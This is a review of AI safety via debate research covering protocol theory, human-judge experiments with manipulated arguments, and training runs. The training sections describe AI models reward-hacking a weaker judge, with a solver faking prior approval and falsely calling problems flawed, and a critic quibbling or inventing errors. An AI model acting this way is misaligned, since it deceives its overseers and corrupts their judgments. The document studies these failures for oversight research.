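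In one physics debate, Beth Barnes was writing both sides of a puzzle about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes believed the distances had to be equal, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. However, an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, seemed to show that one jet would go farther. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

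A judge can't distrust arguments just because they are long, since honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of one honest physics argument and already had around 30 claims. If all 30 had to be right and the judge was independently 99% sure of each, the judge should be only 74% sure of the conclusion (0.99³⁰). The honest debater says the remaining doubt is small, while the dishonest debater says there must be a mistake somewhere. Nearly every claim the judge checks turns out to be correct, whichever debater is right.

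This removed most of the theoretical gain. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA, which roughly covers problems where someone can write out a complete proof and a fast checker, which may use random choices, can verify it. People wouldn't need a debate to check such a proof. An expert can also be justifiably confident in a conclusion without being able to write such a proof, for example by recognizing a pattern from many similar problems they have solved.

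### Prover-estimator debate and its successor

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the second debater's task. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks one of these claims and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. In the next round she breaks that claim down, and she gains if Bob's new estimates conflict with his old one in the direction she predicted. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

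Suppose Alice makes 100 claims, and both debaters know that exactly one is false, but neither knows which. Bob can reject her conclusion while giving each claim a 99% chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only one percentage point and she gains very little. The proof shows that, averaged over many questions, Bob can do about this well against any dishonest argument without needing much more computing power than Alice.

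But Bob can treat a correct 100-step proof in the same way. He can reject the whole proof by giving each step a 1% chance of being wrong, even though he is almost right about every step. The protocol therefore guarantees success to an honest Alice only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in its parts can't easily overturn the conclusion. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong.

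For example, suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies, or a sixth of all studies, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. For a 100-step proof that any single error would invalidate, ρ is 100. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects a mistake in the original definition of stability that had undermined the main theorem.

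How much this protocol solves depends on what one was worried about. Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plainer summary of the work, Beth Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, suggested that it might, because it shows that such arguments needn't let a liar win. Barnes replied that the original problem was telling long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and that the protocol didn't solve the original examples. Both seem right, because the protocol keeps debaters from gaining by lying but may also reject true conclusions that have only a fragile proof. A month before the protocol appeared, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) had listed the absence of obfuscated arguments among its necessary assumptions.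 The protocol satisfies that assumption only where an honest debater can find a stable argument.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol with a stronger guarantee for the same kinds of problems. Bob can either pick one of Alice's claims to examine or make her lose by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. If Alice says that 50 of 99 studies support her, one bad study would reverse the result, so Bob can object. If she says that two thirds support her but most actually disagree, he can check a random study that she says supports her, with at least a one in four chance of finding a false claim. Under this protocol, honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does, rather than only on average.

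If each claim splits into 99 at each of three levels, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. But if ρ is 4, Bob follows a lie all the way down at least once in 64 debates on average, so only 300 debates would catch it about 99% of the time. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box.

Bob's objection is a kind of procedural argument, since it lets Bob win the debate without showing that Alice's conclusion is false. It seems much less open to abuse than a theory argument in Lincoln-Douglas, because a calculation determines whether it is valid. In an ordinary-language debate, though, people would first have to agree on how the conclusion depends on each claim.

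Neither protocol deals with ambiguity. The mathematics assumes that human judgment gives one fixed answer to each written question, but "Does the iceberg's displacement increase?" has no such answer until someone says what it means. Alice could still use a term in one sense when she breaks down a claim and in another when she defends a part of it.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, ran what they describe as the first full test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models, and found that the debate didn't produce truthful reasoning. The debaters settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed little information. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models learn in training, and argue that small scale isn't the only cause. But their starting model had only about one billion parameters, which is tiny by current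 standards, and before training it sometimes failed to give a valid probability. The result is better evidence that the protocol is hard to implement than that the protocol itself is flawed.

### Cross-examination since 2020

Theorists have continued to use copies, as in a version of the 2023 doubly-efficient debate in which each debater queries an independent copy of the other. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, find that this version leaves debaters some freedom even when the verdict is correct. At each step, one debater reports a probability, and the judge accepts small errors, so a debater can bias its reports slightly in the same direction every time without losing.

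Each report reveals very little, but the total information about an unrelated matter can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for errors that persist over several rounds, which limits this strategy. They connect the strategy to framing, since a debater who must tell the truth can still choose which truths to mention and in what order. The result is mathematical, so it doesn't establish how much a language model could influence a person this way.

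Prover-estimator debate dropped both counterarguments and cross-examination. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists as an open problem how to restore them without bringing back obfuscated arguments. Recent experiments with language models have mostly tested simpler formats. In *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, from July 2026, one model proposes an answer, another criticizes it, and a judge decides. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* compares three formats, and the longest adds a rebuttal.

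No published experiment seems to have tested cross-examination of copies with current models. A former policy debater who had come across the OpenAI work made a similar point in May 2026, in *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, and suggested revisiting that work with today's systems. The main practical obstacle of 2019 has largely gone, because researchers can question an earlier copy of a language model by giving the same model the transcript up to the disputed statement, along with any private notes it had made by then, and asking what it meant.

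## Human judges swayed by presentation: the detective-story experiment of 2026

OpenAI's physics debates showed that clever people can find ways to escape refutation, but not how often these would fool a judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues measured something close to this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, published in October 2026. They asked 369 people to judge AI-written debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used a style of argument that exploits a common error of judgment. Verdicts moved toward that side, apparently about as much when it was wrong as when it was right.

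### Four mysteries, 68 debates

Liu and colleagues chose four short mysteries with known culprits. In one, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a party. One AI debater accuses Fiona Duncan, the real thief, whose pointed heels leave dents in the carpet. The other accuses Colonel Barrow, an innocent guest whose suit has very large pockets. In each story, the wrongly accused suspect was the one readers of the original had suspected most after the culprit.

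Each debate has six speeches. The debaters take turns retelling the facts, then accusing their suspect, then rebutting the other side. They may interpret the evidence differently but not invent any. The judges never see the story itself.

For each story, the researchers generated one ordinary debate and 16 altered ones, for a total of 68 debates. In each altered debate, they changed one side using anchoring, fallacies, jargon or verbosity. Six AI models then judged every altered debate, and the researchers compared these verdicts with the models' verdicts on the ordinary version. They kept an altered debate only if at least one model switched to the altered side and none switched away from it. They rewrote the others until those met the same test.

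Each participant read one debate of roughly 600 to 800 words and earned a 50-cent bonus if they picked the side that accused the culprit. Liu and colleagues excluded 31 of the 400 people who finished, nearly all for reading implausibly fast.

### How far verdicts moved

People chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker's arguments were the altered ones, and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker's were. To summarize this, Liu and colleagues fitted the model logit P(first speaker wins) = α + βX. X is 1 if the first side is altered, −1 if the second is, and 0 if neither is. If σ converts the result back to a probability, the average shift is

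Δ = ½[σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)] = ½(0.693 − 0.520), or about 8.6 percentage points.

| Manipulation | What the altered speaker did | Shift in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Made one incriminating point the starting point and measured later evidence against it | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Relied on a faulty inference, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
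| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or technical language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Added another reason, with its own facts and explanation | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The combined effect was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but no single manipulation's effect was, and there was no evidence that the effects differed. Only about 75 people judged each kind of manipulation, and it would take roughly 240 to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8.6-point shift from one of them. The interval accounts for chance differences between participants but not between stories, so the effect in other mysteries could be larger or smaller.

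Verbosity had the largest estimated effect, but the more verbose speaker also gave an extra reason for suspecting someone, which could reasonably sway a judge who hadn't read the story. The other three manipulations are better evidence that style alone can sway people.

The experiment applied each manipulation to the correct side as often as to the wrong side, so its results can show whether a manipulation helps both sides equally or mainly helps the wrong one. The published counts imply that the altered side won about 60% of the time when it accused the culprit and about 57% when it accused the innocent suspect, so these manipulations seem to help both sides about equally. Accuracy was 51% both with and without them, but it would have been about 43% if only the dishonest debater had used them.

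An accuracy of 51% is hardly better than guessing, so even the ordinary debates gave judges very little help. Manipulation also changes judges' choices most easily when the contest is close. In the fitted model, a manipulation multiplied the odds of choosing the altered side by about 1.44. If the same factor applied where judges were right 90% of the time, a dishonest debater's manipulation would lower accuracy only to 86%.

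The debates also lacked the main protection that debate offers, an opponent who can respond to a manipulation. Liu and colleagues altered one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so no opponent pointed out that an impressive phrase meant something ordinary or that an inference was faulty. The 8.6 points therefore measure what a manipulation gains when nobody objects to it, much as a trick in Lincoln-Douglas debate works only if the opponent misses it.

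### Spotting the manipulation

After giving their verdicts, participants said whether either side had seemed biased, and which. Of the 297 who read an altered debate, 88 (30%) identified the altered side. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

Recognizing the manipulation may have made them more resistant to it. But they answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Participants weren't good at detecting manipulation in general, with 55% reporting bias in altered debates and 49% in unaltered ones.

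The 88 were also no better at finding the culprit, with 52% correct compared with 51% for the rest. This makes sense if they distrusted the altered side whether or not it was right, since a judge who learns to discount jargon will also discount it from an honest expert.

Neither experience with debates or detective stories nor familiarity with the particular bias protected judges. People who based their verdict on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Most of that gap came from the necklace story, where the physical clue was the heel marks. In a story about a missing school quarterback, people who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others. They also sided with the altered debater about as often as everyone else, so directing judges to physical evidence might improve their accuracy without making them harder to manipulate.

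### How close this comes to definitions

None of the four manipulations was definitional. The question was who committed an act, so neither side could gain much by disputing what the act was. In the quarterback story, the culprit is the boy's mother, who locked him in a room at home. A definitional maneuver there might have been to argue that a boy in his own house isn't missing, but nobody tried anything like it.

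Anchoring comes closest to definitional maneuvering because it is a mild kind of framing. The speaker opens with one fact, such as the heel marks, and then asks whether anything else in the debate outweighs it. A value criterion in Lincoln-Douglas goes further, since it can make the opponent's evidence irrelevant, while an anchor only makes it seem secondary. The estimated effect of anchoring on verdicts was 9 points, but the interval includes zero, so the study doesn't establish that even this mild version works. If it does, a stronger version might move verdicts more.

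Two of the seven fallacies also resemble persuasive definition. In one, the speaker puts the conclusion into a label, for example by calling an explanation "dishonest" and then citing its dishonesty as proof of an intent to mislead. In the other, the speaker treats a small wrong as a serious one, for example by equating filing evidence late with destroying it. Only 76 people saw any of the seven fallacies, so the study can't isolate the effect of these two.

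Jargon is a weaker parallel. A speaker who says "localized temporal inconsistency" when a witness got a time wrong has changed the words but kept the meaning, while equivocation keeps the word but changes its meaning. Both depend on a judge who doesn't ask what a phrase means.

To catch an equivocation, a judge has to notice that two statements don't fit together. Eight people who read altered debates explained their verdicts by pointing to an inconsistency, and only two of them chose the altered side. This is encouraging, but all eight had read the quarterback story, the one people most often got right.

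The selection of debates also limits the result. Every altered debate had already swayed at least one AI model, so 8.6 points is an estimate for manipulations already known to be effective, not for typical ones. This matters less if the worry is about AI systems trained to win, because training also selects for whatever works. But Liu and colleagues told their debaters which styles to use, so the experiment is evidence that these styles would work, not that a debater would discover them.

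### Evidence that debate helps people judge

Earlier experiments with human judges were more encouraging. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to debate questions about old science fiction stories. Only the debaters had read the story. They could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to end the debate.

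The experiment compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, with no opponent. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. One question was why a Russian spy sold weapons to Cuban agents. A consultant defending the wrong answer, that he wanted them to trouble the Americans, kept quoting his remark that "We favor any disturbance close to the United States," and the judge eventually accepted this answer. In a debate on the same question, the opposing debater quoted a passage in which the spy leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and the judge correctly concluded that he was framing them.

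Michael and colleagues found no advantage for debate when GPT-4 was the debater (judges were 78% accurate with debate and 80% with consultancy). In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a better result from GPT-4-Turbo by generating 16 versions of each argument and using the one that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges were 88% accurate with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

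In tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made verdicts more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the correct side more. This is compatible with the detective study, where the manipulations helped both sides about equally. Khan and colleagues made both debaters more persuasive, and each debater could support its case with quotations that the judge knew were genuine. Under those conditions, becoming more persuasive may largely mean finding better evidence, which is easier for the side that is right, whereas a change of style gives neither side better evidence. The results suggest that the effect of persuasive skill depends on what a debater can do with it.

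Those debates were about fictional stories on which the judge had no opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 factual claims about COVID-19 and 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half skeptical. The debaters were two copies of GPT-4o. Judges gave an answer before and after each session. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

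All three studies found that debate had an advantage of about 10 points over consultancy. But an adviser who is wrong half the time is a weak baseline, so the 6.9 points that judges gained over their own first answers in the COVID-19 debates are more informative. That gain may be fragile. If a dishonest debater could shift the odds by the factor of 1.44 found in the detective study, accuracy would fall from 70.1% to about 62%, slightly below the accuracy of the judges' first answers.

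### Mistakes about what the question meant

If definitional maneuvers often won debates, many wrong verdicts should have depended on what the question meant. Michael and colleagues tagged the causes of every wrong verdict in their debates between people. Their percentages correspond to 24 wrong verdicts in 154 debates. In four, the judge had misread or misinterpreted the question. In three, the question rested on a false assumption or its official answer was plainly wrong. In two, the question depended on slight differences in meaning.

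A debate could have several tags, so questions of meaning contributed to between four and nine of the 24, or at most 6% of all the debates. The most common causes were an honest debater who didn't use important evidence (11 debates) and a judge who overlooked a clear argument (nine). The three tags for questions of meaning appear only twice among the 25 wrong verdicts in consultancies. An opponent may therefore create disputes over wording that a single adviser has no reason to start, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

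These figures probably understate the danger, because both research groups that used science fiction stories avoided ambiguous questions. Michael and colleagues used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. Even so, their debaters rated the official answer as completely arguable about 10% of the time. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that all those readers had also rated unambiguous. They read the transcripts behind every wrong human verdict and found that the most common problem in debates was a weak argument from the correct side, usually because it had chosen poor quotations. The 88% accuracy is therefore little evidence of what happens when a debater can benefit from an unclear word.

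Claims about COVID-19 leave more room for such disputes. One claim was that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical masks at blocking bacterial and viral aerosols. A debater could argue about what counts as a "proper" surgical mask or how large a difference makes one mask less effective. In their main analysis, Rahman and colleagues group mistakes by the judge's beliefs and confidence, not by whether the claim was ambiguous. They also had two AI models classify the debaters' methods of persuasion. Citing conflicting evidence was by far the most common method, appearing in about two thirds of debates. None of the methods they discuss concerns the meaning of words.

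Michael and colleagues limited arguments over meaning by instructing judges to pick the answer that the question's author had marked as correct. A debater who proposed a strained reading then had to persuade the judge that the author meant it. This rule works well when the question has an author with a fixed answer. When someone puts their own question to an AI system, the intended meaning depends on their situation and reasons for asking, which the debaters may have to ask about. Michael and colleagues warn that a debater could use this exchange to talk the person into a framing that leads to an answer against their interests.

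Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how much each debater had focused on facts and how much on semantics. Comparing these ratings with the verdicts would show whether debates about wording produced wrong verdicts more often, including cases where nobody named wording as the cause.

### Speaking order

The detective study suggests that competitive debaters are right to worry about who frames a debate first. Judges found the culprit 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the ordinary debates the gap was wider, 75% against 32%, although the second speaker had the last word.

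Liu and colleagues balanced the speaking order across stories but kept it fixed within each one. The correct side spoke first in the stories about the necklace and the quarterback, and second in the stories about the briefcase and the school trophy. The gap could therefore arise because the necklace and quarterback mysteries were easier.

Votes by readers of the original stories suggest that speaking order isn't the whole explanation. In the trophy mystery, 1,161 readers thought the culprit guilty and only 190 suspected the innocent rival. The necklace mystery was much harder, with 1,040 votes against the culprit and 913 against the rival. Yet among participants who explained their verdicts, 66% got the necklace right and 51% the trophy. Speaking first probably helped, but the debates may also have presented some clues better than others. Running each debate in both orders would separate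 the two effects, and would have been fairly easy here because neither side responded to the other's exact words.

As a precaution, earlier researchers had both debaters write at the same time. Michael and colleagues, like OpenAI's team, did this for opening statements, and Khan and colleagues did it in every round. Khan's team also found that AI judges were sensitive to position, so they showed each debate to the AI judge twice, with the debaters' order reversed the second time, and randomized the order for human judges.

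These precautions remove an unfair advantage but don't make a judge more perceptive. If the same mysteries had produced 75% accuracy in one order and 32% in the other, averaging the two would give about 54%. Neither side would benefit from its position, but accuracy would still be close to the 50% expected from guessing.

AI judges may favor the second speaker. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, compared simultaneous debates with sequential ones, where the second speaker can answer the first within each round. Their judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, significantly favored the second speaker in the sequential format. The detective debates hint at the same pattern. The six AI models that screened them chose the second speaker in 15 of 24 verdicts on the ordinary debates, while people chose the first speaker 71% of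 the time. The sample is only four debates, but it is a reason not to assume that an order that seems fair to an AI judge will be fair to a person.

### Questions with no agreed answer

Carro and colleagues chose questions that had no correct answer, mainly moral dilemmas. They started with 300, including whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity, and kept the 145 on which each of four AI models gave a consistent answer when the researchers reworded the question. They treated these answers as the models' beliefs.

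Before each sequential debate, researchers described to the model a judge whose outlook conflicted with its belief, then asked which side it would defend. The models tended to choose the side the described judge would like. The actual judge, which was instructed to be objective, found models more persuasive when they defended their own beliefs. But when another AI model compared the arguments directly, it gave higher ratings to those that went against the debater's beliefs, especially for clarity and relevance.

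Carro and colleagues take the advantage in persuasion as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. This support is weaker than it may seem, because a model can consistently believe something false and might then defend it as effectively as a truth. The result does suggest that conviction, or whatever produces consistent answers, makes a debater more convincing.

Researchers can't detect a successful maneuver on questions like these by counting wrong verdicts. The speaking-order result suggests they could instead change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the verdict changes. For the question about artificial general intelligence, a debater could win by deciding how likely a disaster must be before it counts as a "threat". Researchers could fix that threshold in advance for half the debates, leave it open for the rest, and compare how often each side wins.

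## Training AI debaters with an AI judge

In the detective-story experiment, researchers told the AI debaters which styles to use. In training, a debater instead tries many arguments and learns to repeat the kinds that win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that a Google DeepMind team trained this way on mathematics problems. The model learned to find real gaps in solutions, but it also learned to quibble about the wording of the problems, though nobody had asked it to.

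### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

The same model acted as both solver and critic. As the solver, it wrote a solution ending in a final answer. As the critic, it read the problem and the solution and wrote a short critique. In either role, it could reason privately before writing. The judge was a smaller model that stayed the same throughout training. It read the whole exchange and decided whether the final answer was correct, with instructions not to judge the reasoning.

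The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each debate. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. For example, if six verdicts favored the solver and two favored the critic, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

The problems resembled those in the AIME, a demanding exam for American high school students, and each had a known answer. In the debates, the researchers used these answers only to measure progress. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the problems they held back for testing. The solver started slightly below the judge's level and soon overtook it, so for most of the training a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

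For comparison, the team trained one solver with the same judge but no critic, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). It trained another with rewards based on the true answers, which gives a rough upper limit on performance.

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

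Debate added 2.1 points out of a possible 4.7, or about 45% of the gap. That percentage is imprecise because the ceiling comes from one training run, compared with three runs without a critic and four with a critic. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but concede that this estimate is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

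### Why stability matters more than the peak

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver had learned to exploit the judge by sounding authoritative, taking shortcuts and writing as if others had already approved its work. Less than a third of the way through training, 90% of its solutions were written as if already approved. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy rose more slowly, leveled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there.

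The researchers found the peaks by checking solutions against the true answers. A developer who uses debate because nobody knows the answers can't do that. They see only the reward and can't tell from it when accuracy starts to fall, so they will probably train for too long. The accuracy of the final model therefore matters more to them than the peak accuracy during training.

To track the judge, Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

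MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN)/√((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, and FN is the number of correct answers it rejects. TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts. In the following invented example, the solver gets 70 of 100 problems right both early and late in training.

| Invented numbers | Early | Late |
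|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted, out of 70 | 63 | 69 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 30 | 9 | 27 |
| Solver's average reward | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Judge's MCC | 0.61 | 0.20 |

The solver has only become better at getting wrong answers past the judge, although it seems to have improved a great deal. In the real experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic and took much longer to decline with one.

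Some of this stability may come from slower training. To keep the two-player version stable, the team cut the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, by three quarters. Only half of each batch trained the solver. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so none shows how a lone solver would have done with slower training.

A second experiment suggests that pace isn't the whole explanation. The team weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The lone solver then exploited it very quickly. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver answer the critique helped more, even though both versions trained two players. With this rebuttal, accuracy under the weakened judge nearly matched accuracy under the normal judge without a rebuttal.

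### What the critic learned

Some of the critic's objections were excellent. In one problem, the solver had to find the smallest possible product of two sums built from three positive numbers. The solver found a lower limit for one of the sums and assumed the sum could reach it. The critic, limited to 100 words, replied that at this value a certain equation has only one real solution, when the problem needs three. The judge checked the claim and ruled against the solver.

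The critic's other main strategy was to object to ambiguities in the problem, such as its failure to specify whether the numbers were real or complex. (Complex numbers include the square roots of negative numbers.) The critic learned this definitional maneuver from training alone. According to Kenton and colleagues, it sometimes won a few of the eight verdicts but rarely a majority. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did.

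This happens because the critic can earn more by complaining about wording than by conceding. Suppose the solver is right and the critic can't find a mistake. If the critic concedes, nearly all the verdicts go to the solver and the critic earns about 0. If it complains about the wording and wins two verdicts, it earns 0.25. Even if the complaint wins two verdicts only a quarter of the time and none otherwise, the critic earns 0.06 on average, more than it would earn by conceding. At its peak, the solver was right in about three quarters of its attempts, so in most debates the critic had no wrong answer to expose. Training also generated several critiques of the same solution, which put quibbles in direct competition with concessions.

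A quibble that persuades the judge a quarter of the time gets an average reward of 0.25 whether the judge gives one verdict or the team averages eight. The team could instead have rewarded the critic only for winning a majority of the eight. The quibble's average reward would fall to about 0.03, the probability of winning at least five verdicts if they are independent, but that is still more than the reward for conceding. A majority rule would also give nothing to a critic that found a subtle error and convinced the judge three times out of eight, making it harder for critics to learn to find real errors.

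A more basic problem is that a critic loses only space when an objection fails, much as a policy debate team loses only time when a topicality argument fails. Kenton and colleagues tried allowing draws in preliminary runs, but the results were no better than with no critic.

The solver had its own wording maneuver, declaring a problem flawed. This claim was always suspect because the solver's instructions stated that every question was solvable. Declaring problems flawed was one of the habits associated with high rewards for wrong answers when there was no critic, and the solver still did it occasionally when a critic was present.

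### Whether quibbling makes answers more precise

A successful quibble takes reward away from a solver that has done nothing wrong. In the basic version of the game, the solver can't reply, so it can only protect itself by addressing the complaint in advance. For instance, it could state that it takes x to be real, or show that the answer is the same whether or not x is real. Training might therefore push the solver to define its terms, which would make its answers more useful because people wouldn't have to guess which reading it relies on.

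One published debate gives an example of such an answer. The task was to find the values of x for which three expressions are consecutive terms of a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed ratio. The solver answered 64 and 1/4. It wrote out the terms and the ratio for each value and separately checked the case where the first term is zero. The critic accused it of handling that case inconsistently. The judge worked through the accusation and rejected it.

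The critic missed a better objection. When x is 1/4, the terms are −2, 0 and 0, so the ratio is zero. Some definitions of a geometric sequence exclude a zero ratio, which would leave 64 as the only answer. The answer key counted both values, but the critic could fairly have asked which definition applied. The solver had at least stated that the ratio was zero, so a reader could see what its second answer depended on.

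This is a single example from about 60% of the way through training. Kenton and colleagues don't report whether solutions became more explicit about their assumptions over time, and they found that the solver kept taking shortcuts. The pressure toward precision was probably weak, since a quibble only sometimes earned a reward, and then only part of it. That pressure could also push solvers toward long lists of qualifications, which would protect them from quibbles without making the answers clearer.

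### Why critiques had to be short

In preliminary runs, critiques had no length limit. The critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favored longer arguments. (The human judges of the detective stories may have had the same weakness.) The solver's accuracy then collapsed, because it lost almost regardless of what it wrote and training gave it little incentive to answer correctly.

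The team responded by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs, with a penalty that grew with the excess. All three limits kept training stable. At 150 words the critic used more emphatic language and could occasionally dominate, but the solver's accuracy did not drop. Kenton and colleagues think that without some such restriction, debaters will by default be trained to exploit the judge.

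In a blog post with the same title as their paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute the critic's advantage to going second. The critic can adapt to the solution it sees, while the solver has to write something that will survive any possible critique. A long critique also resembles a Lincoln-Douglas speech full of tricks, because each additional complaint is another chance to persuade the judge.

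The cap also limits good critiques, since a critic may not have room to explain a subtle error. This could matter a great deal for definitions, because exposing an equivocation takes a lot of space, as OpenAI's physics debaters found, while complaining that a problem doesn't specify whether x is real takes about ten words. A cap may therefore hinder the honest treatment of ambiguity more than it hinders quibbling. But it does force the critic to choose its best objection, and when the answer to a mathematics problem is wrong, that should usually be the real error.

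### Why instructions to be honest did not help

In most of the debate runs, the critic's instructions called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions, raise only errors that changed the answer, and treat misleading the judge as a failure. In another version, the instructions were to make the strongest possible case against the solution. By the end of training, critics with either set of instructions behaved the same way, and both nitpicked.

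Instructions affect what a model does at the start, but training strengthens whatever is rewarded. An honest critic concedes whenever the solver is right and gets almost no reward for conceding. Each time the model quibbles and wins two verdicts, it becomes a little more likely to quibble again. After enough training steps, the instruction to concede has little influence.

The same process can also correct bad instructions. When the researchers told the solver to give convincing wrong answers, it did so at first, sometimes clumsily. It then learned to ignore the instruction, with or without a critic, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win, and it reached roughly the usual peak accuracy. But when the researchers told a critic to mislead the weakened judge, it kept inventing errors until the end of training, and the judge kept believing it. Honesty helped the solver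 win, but it didn't help a critic facing a correct solution, and no one could reply to the critic in that version of the game.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't regard a dishonest critic as a failure in itself. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defense attorney, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. After training, developers would keep only the solver's first answer, so the critic's lies matter only if they spoil what the solver learns. The researchers still call the critic's behavior a limitation. Its critiques pointed out specific mistakes but also contained many superficial attempts to impress the judge.

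This defense is reasonable when the verdict serves only as a training reward. It fails if a person reads the debate to decide what to believe, because that person also reads the quibbles. Using one model for both roles, as Kenton and colleagues did, also carries some risk. The model keeps what it learned as the critic even after the critic's text is discarded, and the experiment didn't test whether that affects its behavior elsewhere.

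A critic trained to tell the truth may also struggle to persuade the judge. In a separate test, the team rewarded the critic according to the true answers while the solver stayed fixed. The critic learned to label solutions as correct or incorrect reasonably well when that was its only task, but it improved only slowly when it had to convince the judge of the truth. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or too inconsistent for the critic to learn what worked.

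### Judges that check and judges that defer

How much reward a debater can get for a quibble depends on how the judge responds to it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied this without training any models. They paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming problems and on visual puzzles from the benchmark ARC-AGI-2. Their critic could agree with the proposed answer, so it had no particular reason to quibble. They compared debate with a version of consultancy in which one model defends an answer it chose.

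They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approves everything scores badly. They also reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had worked through the problem themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debate's gain in macro-F1 (points) | Judge did its own check: consultancy | Judge did its own check: debate |
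|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge. Those judges also did less checking after the critic gave its opinion, and tended to summarize that opinion as if it were testimony. It seems a quibble could easily mislead such a judge, since nothing prompts it to check whether the disputed reading would change the answer.

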